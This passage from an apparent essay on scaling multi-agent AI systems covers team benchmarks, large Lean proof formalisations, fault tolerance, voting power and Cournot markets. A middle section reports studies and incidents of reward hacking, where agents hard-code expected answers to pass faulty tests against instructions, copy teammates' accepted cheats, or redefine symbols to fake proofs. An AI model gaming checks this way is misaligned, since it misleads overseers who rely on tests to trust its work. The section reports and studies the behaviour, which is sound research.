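|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all the team arrangements and tasks was −0.3%.

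The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same material in sequence and covered less of it.

Planning in Minecraft, a video game about gathering and building, offers almost no work that can be divided among agents. To make a wall of diorite, a type of stone, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. The centralised teams gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the crafting needed its own agent. In Amdahl's terms, nearly all of this job is sequential, so splitting it had no benefit, and the team's messages used up part of the budget for the task.

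The researchers also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success from the model, the task and the way the agents coordinate. Its R² on configurations held out of the fitting was 0.373, a modest fit that accounted for about 37% of the variation in their success. A much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so measuring coordination added little. The full equation was better at ranking, and picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice.

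One rule of thumb from the study is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and task set that the researchers checked. But the evidence for the statistical term behind the threshold becomes only suggestive when they treat the six task sets, rather than the 260 configurations, as the independent observations.

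Teams in the main experiment had at most four agents. A side experiment with two Google models went up to nine, and the weaker model did best with seven. The number of turns grew roughly as the team size to the power 1.7. One agent averaged 7.2 turns, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 for ten agents. The researchers conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. That limit follows from the fixed budget, so a team whose budget grows with its size need not reach it. The study measured how often agents succeeded, not how quickly, so it can't rule out that some teams finished sooner.

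### A trial with up to 256 agents

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) covers more than 25,000 task runs in total, with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. In the largest groups, agents chose their own roles and could decide not to take part. Another language model scored quality on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The scores were 0.964 with 64 agents, 0.962 with 96, 0.958 with 128 and 0.967 with 256, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.61). Using 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much as using 64.

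About 45% of the 256 agents stayed idle, so at most roughly 140 were useful. The 64-agent groups scored just as well, and in an earlier part of the study, with fixed roles, groups of 8 scored 0.954 and groups of 64 scored 0.949. The useful number for tasks like these may be eight or fewer. The smallest groups had four agents, so the study doesn't show whether a single agent would have been enough.

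The tasks explain much of this. The comparison from 64 to 256 agents used the easiest of four levels, with jobs of three to five steps in a single field, such as a security review of a program's interface. A five-step job can't occupy 256 agents, and a score of 0.96 leaves little room to improve. On the hardest level, where stakeholders had conflicting interests, quality was only 0.614 with groups of 32 and 64. That left room for improvement, but Dochkina didn't run larger groups there. All the tasks were also artificial.

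Four times the agents cost 4.6 times as much, even with nearly half of them idle. That is slightly more than proportional, though Dochkina describes the scaling as "sub-linear". Idle agents probably still add to the cost, since an agent has to read about the task before it can decide to abstain.

The best way of organising the agents was also the slowest. Agents took turns, each seeing what the earlier ones had finished before choosing what to add. With 16 agents on multi-stage tasks, this scored 0.875, against 0.767 when one agent assigned the work. But each added agent makes the wait longer, so the speed that dividing the work is supposed to provide is lost. Dochkina suggests having agents work in batches, with each batch reading the output of the ones before.

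### The large mathematical projects of 2026

Some jobs have tens of thousands of parts. In 2026, three organisations each put large numbers of agents to work on a single mathematical project. Two of the projects translated existing proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Human proofs skip steps that experts find obvious, but Lean proofs must include them.

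Anthropic used dozens of agents running its Claude model to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long. The agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from people. It has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

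The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that a group at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents shared this tree and used it to see which theorems depend on which and to decide what to prove next.

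In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the unit of work is a card, which holds one theorem statement and, once Lean accepts it, the proof. Before an agent worked on a card, others usually checked that its statement was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma labelled as a few days' work needed a result that the project had estimated would take months. It found a shortcut for the one case that Fermat's theorem required. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

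The second, larger project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a plan, or blueprint. The finished work draws on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. Formalizing the proof also exposed 34 notable problems in the published record that Axiom had to resolve.

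Work of this kind suits many agents because it keeps both of the slowdowns Gunther describes small. To use a theorem, an agent needs to know its statement but not its proof, and Prove2Me stores the two in separate files. Agents mostly coordinate through the shared map, so they don't need a link to every other agent. Lean checks each proof, so a faulty one can't spread to the theorems built on it. But Lean can't tell whether a statement is the one the project needs, so agents still had to check each other's statements.

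Even when work can be divided, some parts must wait for others. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, a project led from Tsinghua University that formalised part of the same classification. Its network has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of statements that each depend on the one before has 458. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could finish at most about 66 times faster than one (30,298 divided by 458). In practice, running independent tasks in parallel was 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time. To avoid conflicts, FormaTheoria made changes one at a time if they might affect the whole project. Amdahl's law describes how such sequential steps limit the speedup.

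The Fermat proof has a similar number of theorems, so such a project could plausibly keep dozens of agents busy. By contrast, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions and carries a $1 million prize. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports 88 hours of work on the problem and 17 hours of formal verification. If every agent ran throughout, the 88 hours add up to about 100 years of agent time.

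Nobody had a proof to translate in this case, so the agents had to find one. Extra agents help with that too, as they do in any search whose results can be checked reliably. But the reported time may understate the effort. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had taken advantage of leaked research details.

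OpenAI's next large release needed far fewer than 10,000 agents per problem. In October it published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from giving one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Working on many problems this way is close to Gustafson's ideal, because separate problems need no coordination and a company with more computers can attempt more of them.

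None of the three large projects was compared with a smaller team doing the same job, so their speed-ups are unknown. Half as many agents might have taken twice as long on Fermat's theorem, or hardly any longer. Anthropic's researchers did use a smaller set-up, with three personal Claude subscriptions, to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. That took three days, but the job was different and smaller, so it is another example of Gustafson's point rather than a test of Amdahl's.

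## Do more agents make a system more fault tolerant?

A system is fault tolerant if it keeps working when some of its parts fail. Extra agents can act as spares. Suppose a job needs only one working agent, and each agent works 90% of the time, independently of the others. Three agents are all down 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so at least one works 99.9% of the time. With six agents, at least one works 99.9999% of the time.

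Now suppose that some fault, such as a power cut, stops every agent at once 1% of the time. Three agents then keep the system going about 98.9% of the time, and even a million can't keep it going more than 99% of the time. Any larger improvement has to come from preventing the shared fault.

Extra agents can also make a system less reliable. If ten agents work in a chain, each succeeds 90% of the time, and the job fails when any of them fails, then the job succeeds 35% of the time. An eleventh agent would lower that to 31%. Agents that give wrong answers are harder to compensate for than agents that stop. If each of three agents is right 90% of the time and nobody can tell which ones are wrong, the system has to follow the majority, which is right 97.2% of the time.

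### Programs that fail together

Software engineers hoped that versions of a program written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers work from one specification, a computer runs all their versions, and the system uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

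Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. All 27 then ran on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test fewer than 130 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed together. Some mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well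 as zero. Versions from both universities had faults of this kind. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same parts of a problem, because some parts are harder than others.

Voting among three versions would still have cut failures about 19-fold, compared with more than 600-fold if failures had been independent. The published counts imply that a single version failed on an average of 702 of the million tests, while two or more versions in a random set of three failed together on about 37. The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other software.

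Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that program versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need, because joint failures should be too rare to observe. The question has become practical again because language models write programs cheaply. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to experiment with producing many versions of a program from one specification. Versions written by copies of one model may well share faults, since 30 copies were equivalent to fewer than two independent agents in the voting experiments.

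### When a faulty agent sends false messages

A majority vote protects a group only if everyone counts the same votes. Suppose one honest agent votes to attack, another votes to retreat, and a third, faulty agent tells the first "attack" and the second "retreat". Each honest agent then counts a two-to-one majority for its own choice, so one attacks and the other retreats.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) works out how many agents it takes to prevent this. Its generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any general, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

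Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. The commander might be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to obey and attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently by sending each a different order.

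A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they received from the commander, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

In general, tolerating f faulty agents takes at least 3f + 1 agents. Three generals can't cope with one traitor, for example, so nine can't cope with three. If nine could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of three of the nine. A larger group can tolerate more faulty agents, but always fewer than a third of its members, so a hundred agents can tolerate up to 33.

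The result assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can detect a missing message. A traitor can say anything, including different things to different generals. If generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors, because the other generals can compare signed orders and detect a commander who sent conflicting ones.

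Agreement takes f + 1 rounds of messages, and in the basic method each lieutenant repeatedly relays what it has heard to the others. The table shows how quickly the number of messages grows if the lieutenants don't combine them.

| Faulty agents tolerated | Agents needed | Rounds | Messages to settle one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | about 4 million |

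Most of these messages are needed to tolerate more faults. Protecting a group of N agents against only one faulty agent takes (N − 1)² messages with the basic method, which is 9,801 for 100 agents.

The 3f + 1 rule means that a suitable method exists, but language-model agents that only exchange proposals may not find it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4 to 16 agents tried to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with everyone agreeing on a number that one of them had started with. The rate was 46.6% for groups of 4 and 33.3% for groups of 16. Most failed runs ran out of time.

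In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents and a growing number of malicious ones. Under the 3f + 1 rule, 15 honest agents should be able to tolerate up to seven malicious ones, but in one set of ten trials with two malicious agents, the honest agents agreed only once. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when each honest agent filtered the proposals before choosing its own, discarding as many of the highest and as many of the lowest as there were malicious agents. The filter kept working with more than seven malicious agents, but only because they had been instructed to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers in the middle of the range. Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so stronger models may agree more easily.

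### Robot swarms

Having many robots did help in a swarm of 1,024 small robots called Kilobots, which a team at Harvard University described in 2014. Each robot moved by vibration, couldn't steer accurately over long distances, and could communicate only with robots within about 10 centimetres. All of them ran the same program and stored an image of the shape they had to form. Four specially programmed robots marked the starting point. The others moved slowly around the edge of the group, worked out their positions from their distances to neighbours, and stopped once they had filled a place in the shape.

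The full swarm formed two shapes in about 12 hours each, and smaller groups completed 11 further trials. Every trial succeeded without anyone repairing or recharging a robot. The shapes were slightly warped, and traffic jams formed behind slow robots.

Faults were more common in larger groups. If each robot had a 0.1% chance of getting stuck during a run, a group of 30 would have a 3% chance of at least one stuck robot, and a group of 1,024 a 64% chance. One stuck robot could block the whole edge. A robot could detect that it was stuck only when the distances to its neighbours stopped changing as expected. It could then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. A robot pushed out of place by another could recalculate its position. No robot had an assigned place in the shape, so any robot could fill any gap.

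These methods needed spare robots and a few working neighbours, so a swarm of a hundred would have had much the same protection. The team didn't compare fault tolerance at different swarm sizes.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied a swarm that becomes less reliable as it grows. Ten robots had to move together towards a light, and it took at least five to make progress. A dead robot did little harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and moved around it. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked did much more harm, because the others kept trying to stay close to it. The group took 387 seconds on average to leave a dead robot behind and 879 seconds to escape a partly failed one. With two partly failed robots, the group reached the light in only six of ten runs.

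A larger group takes longer to escape because it moves more slowly and has further to go. In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, the escape time grows in proportion to N. The expected number of failures per minute also grows with N, so the expected number during an escape grows roughly with N². They assumed that the group can cope if no more than 10% of its robots have failed, and that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing. Ten robots then have about 0.3 failures during an escape and can tolerate one. Forty robots have about 4.6 and can tolerate four, so the larger swarm's reliability is about 50%.

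The model extrapolates from data on ten robots to groups of up to a hundred, so its estimates are rough. If robots lasted 24 hours on average before failing, the largest swarm with 90% reliability would have 70 robots instead of 20. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes repairing robots before they fail completely, which did at least as well as waiting for failures in almost all the cases tested.

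### How a fault spreads

The partly failed robots held back only the robots near them, but some faults can spread from agent to agent. Suppose each affected agent passes a false claim to an average of R others. If R is below 1, the spread dies out. At R = 0.6, one affected agent leads to an average of 2.5 in total, including the first, whether the population is a thousand or a million. If R is above 1, the number of affected agents can grow until there are few left to affect.

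R, the average number of agents to which one faulty agent passes its fault, is roughly the number of contacts that agent has multiplied by the chance of passing the fault to each. With six neighbours and a 10% chance, R is 0.6 in a population of any size. Contacts per agent therefore matter more than the number of agents, unless contacts increase with that number. If every agent reads what all the others write and the chance is only 1%, R is about 0.15 for 16 agents and 2.55 for 256.

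Cutting links slows the spread of errors, but agents also use their links to check one another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models both effects. In its example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time and must reach 90% by voting with its neighbours, which takes 16 neighbours if all the opinions are independent. When a third of the agents exposed to an error accept it, R is 0.64 and the error dies out. When two-thirds accept it, R is 1.28, and no arrangement of links is both accurate enough and safe from spreading errors. But if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours, extra links weaken the existing ones and R stays the same.

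Niu and colleagues also planted a false claim in groups of six agents running xAI's grok-4.3. About a third of the first agent's neighbours accepted the claim, regardless of how many links that agent had. The first agent therefore misled an average of 0.67 others with two links, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five.

### Cheating among language-model agents

The largest experiments on this kind of spread concern reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and told them to stop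 and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the number the test expected.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams of 4 and 16 could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. The wording therefore explains the first cheats better than being in a team does.

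When agents saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. The table gives the main comparisons in which Vaid changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Cheated before the change | Cheated after it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
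| The same, gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| The same, gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a new agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. The total of 20,111 agents also overstates the variety of the evidence, because it counts each agent once per round and 16,129 of those counted ran one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The other models appeared only in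 the last three experiments.

Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop others from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Some of them might have cheated anyway, since 33% did so in the first team experiment with nothing to copy. Agents may learn a method from the cheat as well as taking it as permission, because even a rejected cheat shows them code that passes the test.

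To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels to show what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

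The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates how much agents copied one another. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Neighbours could therefore have cheated for the same reason without copying. The team experiments are stronger evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Cheating also depended on the problem, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second one.

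Vaid didn't vary network size, so the experiments can't show whether cheating spreads further among 256 agents than among 50. Each agent had six neighbours, and under the simple theory early growth would be similar in both. Vaid did compare team sizes when the record was empty and agents had nothing to copy. None of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did, so belonging to a large team did not itself lead to cheating.

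Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. Of the warned agents, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents pass on by persuading one another, also found that the ideas did not spread among agents explicitly warned about such ideas.

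Something similar has happened outside controlled experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to make an unproved conjecture trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones while looking for useful techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

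It can be hard to tell how much of such an incident is due to contagion. In another case, agents used a message board to share ways of cheating, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

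## Why does one agent's choice matter less in a large population?

An agent can affect others directly, as a cheat does when its neighbours copy it, or only through a total, such as the number of cars on a road or votes for a candidate. When only the total matters, each of the N agents contributes one part in N. But an agent's influence doesn't always shrink in proportion to 1/N, and in elections the rate can vary widely.

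### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose an even number of people vote between two candidates, each by tossing a fair coin. One more vote decides the result only if the others tie. Four other voters can vote in 16 equally likely ways, six of which are ties, so the extra vote decides the result 37.5% of the time. With N other voters, the chance is the number of ways to choose half of them, divided by 2^N. For large N this is close to √(2/(πN)), a formula that *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives from an argument Lionel Penrose published in 1946.

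If all the other voters choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin, the chance that they tie, leaving one more vote to decide the election, is about 8% with 100 other voters and 0.8% with 10,000. The chance falls only tenfold when the number of voters grows a hundredfold, because the totals cluster around an even split. With 10,000 voters, a candidate's total is typically within about 50 votes of 5,000.

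Suppose instead that each voter has a 51% chance of choosing candidate A. With 100 other voters, this hardly changes the chance of a tie. With 10,000, A's expected total is 5,100, which is 100 votes, or two standard deviations, above a tie. The chance of a tie is then about 0.1%, compared with 0.8% when each voter is equally likely to choose either candidate. With a million other voters, it is about 1 in 10⁹⁰.

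Theorists using this model have reached very different estimates of the chance that one vote is decisive. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) cites one author who put it at roughly 1 in √N and another who put it at about 1 in 10^2,659 for an American presidential election. The first assumed an exactly even split, and the second assumed a plausible share for a close election, such as 50.5%.

Both versions assume the voters' lean is known exactly. In the last column of the table below, the lean is uncertain, with an average of 51% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

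| Other voters | No lean | Lean of exactly 51% | Lean of 51%, give or take 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 80,000 |

When the lean is uncertain, the chance of a tie eventually falls in proportion to 1/N. As the electorate grows, the range of plausible vote shares stays the same width, but the number of possible totals within it grows with N, so each total becomes less likely. In the extreme case, every lean from 0% to 100% is equally likely. All N + 1 possible totals are then equally likely too, and the chance of a tie is exactly 1/(N + 1).

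In real elections, the chance that one vote decides the result fits 1/N much better than 1/√N, where N is the number of voters. If voters chose by tossing coins, the winner's percentage margin would shrink in proportion to N^(−0.5), and large American states would have far closer elections than small ones. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) found that state margins in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 shrank only as N^(−0.16). Other American and European elections showed a similarly weak relationship.

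To test why, they also removed the national swing from each election and shuffled congressional districts at random into imaginary states, which broke up any shared regional opinion. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the coin-toss value. Shared swings of opinion therefore explain why large electorates don't produce the near-ties that independent voting would.

Ord gives a lower limit on the probability of a tie that needs very little data. If the forecast of a candidate's vote share has a single peak, then on at least one side of the halfway mark, results never become less likely as they get closer to a tie. That side has a total probability of at least p, the underdog's chance of winning, spread over about N/2 possible results, where N is the number of voters. A tie must therefore have a probability of at least 2p/N, which is 1 in 5N if the underdog has a 10% chance. The limit is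 low in one-sided contests, where p is small. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Gelman notes that a presidential tie in California is far less likely than 1 in 20 million, roughly the number of voters there.

Whether a 1/N chance is negligible depends on whose interests count. A voter's own expected benefit shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the expected benefit to the whole population can stay the same because the total benefit grows with N. The same is true of traffic. On the narrow roads that widen with the population, one more car delays each of the roughly N/2 other drivers on its road by 40/N minutes, which adds up to about 20 minutes in a population of any size.

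People may not act on their true chance of being decisive. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) first models voters who know this chance, and almost nobody votes. Because real turnout is much higher, the paper then models voters who act on how decisive they believe they are.

### Firms that choose how much to sell

In a market, an agent's influence on the price affects its incentives. The standard model is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until everything is sold. Suppose the price is 100 − Q, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

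A firm that makes one more unit earns the price minus 10 on that unit. But the extra unit also lowers the price by 1, which costs the firm 1 on every other unit it sells. A firm that sells q units should therefore expand until the price minus 10 equals q. With N identical firms, total output Q is Nq, so 100 − Nq − 10 = q. Each firm therefore makes 90/(N + 1) units, and the price is 10 + 90/(N + 1).

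| Firms | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 506 | 1,519 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 324 | 1,296 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 10.89 | 0.79 | 79 |

Each firm in this model knows that an extra unit lowers the price by 1, whether there are two firms or a hundred. But a firm with 0.89 units to sell loses very little when the price falls, so self-interest leads it to behave almost like a price-taker, a firm that treats the price as fixed and keeps expanding until the price falls to its cost. Economists often assume that firms are price-takers, but here the price gets close to cost without that assumption and without any firm intending it.

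### Two firms and four firms in the laboratory

In the formula, the price falls smoothly as firms are added, but experiments with people show a sharper difference between two firms and four. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reviews earlier experiments and reports new ones with groups of two to five participants acting as firms. Pairs sometimes colluded, holding output below the Nash equilibrium level to keep the price up. Groups of three tended to produce about the equilibrium amount. Groups of four and five never colluded. They typically produced the equilibrium amount or more, and in some groups output came close to the level at which price equals cost.

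Later studies mostly agree that collusion is more common with fewer firms. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes several of them. Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the difference between two and four firms when participants couldn't punish one another. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found collusion more often with two firms than with three when participants couldn't communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant in their sample of managers.

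Collusion might need longer to develop than most of these experiments last. In an earlier study, behaviour was very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods but slowly became collusive over 1,200. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the long version and got the same result with two firms. With four, no group became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium level throughout. They concluded that four firms still behave like many, even over 1,200 periods.

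Shrinking influence can't explain all of these results. If it were the only cause, two firms would produce 60 units in total in the example above and four would produce 72. In the experiments, pairs sometimes produced less than the equilibrium amount, and groups of four often produced more, so adding firms also changed how people played. Repeated play can let small groups sustain collusion, but the experiments suggest that this possibility largely disappears once there are four firms, at least when they can't talk.

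### Populations with no individual influence

In a model with any finite number of traders, each has some influence on prices. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that economists contradicted themselves by using these models while assuming that no trader could affect prices. He instead represented the traders as all the points on a line from 0 to 1. Total demand is then an integral, the area under a curve, and changing the curve at a single point doesn't change the area. One trader therefore has exactly zero influence, but a group that covers part of the line can still affect total demand.

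Aumann used this model to compare two ideas of a stable market. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given, and supply equals demand at those prices. The core, which is defined without prices, is the set of divisions of goods where no group of traders could do better by trading only among themselves.

When two people trade apples for oranges, many deals can leave both better off than not trading. The deals that leave no further gains from trade form the core, and only some of them match a competitive equilibrium. With more traders, anyone offered a poor deal can look for better partners, so fewer deals survive. Aumann proved that with a continuum of traders, the core and the set of competitive equilibria are the same, which is not true in general for any finite number of traders. Free bargaining in the continuum therefore leads to competitive prices, just as self-interest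 among a hundred Cournot firms leads to nearly competitive ones.

A continuum also removes problems caused by indivisible choices. Suppose three people each want either two units of something or none, and a shop has three units. At a high price nobody buys, at a low price they want six units in total, and at the price where they are indifferent between two units and none, total demand can be 0, 2, 4 or 6. No price makes demand equal three. With 3,000 such people and 3,000 units, 1,500 people can buy two each at the price where everyone is indifferent. *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1966) proves that, under standard assumptions, a continuum market has a competitive equilibrium even when people have preferences like these.

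Schmeidler (1973), in *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, extended the idea from markets to games by showing that, with a restriction on payoffs, a game with a continuum of players has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. Matching pennies shows why a large population helps. Two people each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by switching. Suppose instead there are 1,000 people of each kind, each playing everyone in the other group. If half of each group choose heads and half choose tails, everyone wins half their games and nobody can do better by switching.

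A continuum is an approximation, like treating water as a continuous fluid although it consists of molecules. Carmona showed that the approximation is good for a broad class of games, in which the equilibria of the continuum version are the limits of approximate equilibria of similar large finite games. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent could gain only a small amount by changing its choice. The continuum is also the starting point for mean-field games.

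### Equilibria that survive a change of rules

Small games can be very sensitive to details that nobody knows, such as who moves first. Kalai proved in *Large Robust Games* (2004) that this sensitivity fades in many games as the number of players grows. His 2002 draft gives the example of a choice between two computers, I and M. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one. A player gets 0.1 for choosing the computer they prefer, plus 0.9 times the share of other players who make the same choice. If everyone chooses at the same time without knowing the others' preferences, everyone choosing the computer they prefer is an equilibrium.

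With two players, this equilibrium fails if one moves first. If the second player prefers M but sees the first choose I, they get 0.9 by choosing I and only 0.1 by choosing M. With 1,000 players, the tenth player might prefer M and see nine people choose I, but the payoff depends on the final totals. If the remaining players follow their own preferences, they will split about evenly, so the tenth player still does better with M.

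A player who could see everyone else's choices would want to switch only if more than 55.6% of them had chosen the other computer. The chance of that is 38% with 10 other players, 14% with 100 and about 0.02% with 1,000.

Kalai's theorem covers far more than the order of moves. Players can also talk, see some of the others' choices, commit themselves in advance or change their minds. For any small gain ε, the probability that any player ever has a chance to gain more than ε by departing from the equilibrium is at most A·B^N, where A and B are constants and B is below 1. This bound shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The theorem needs four conditions:

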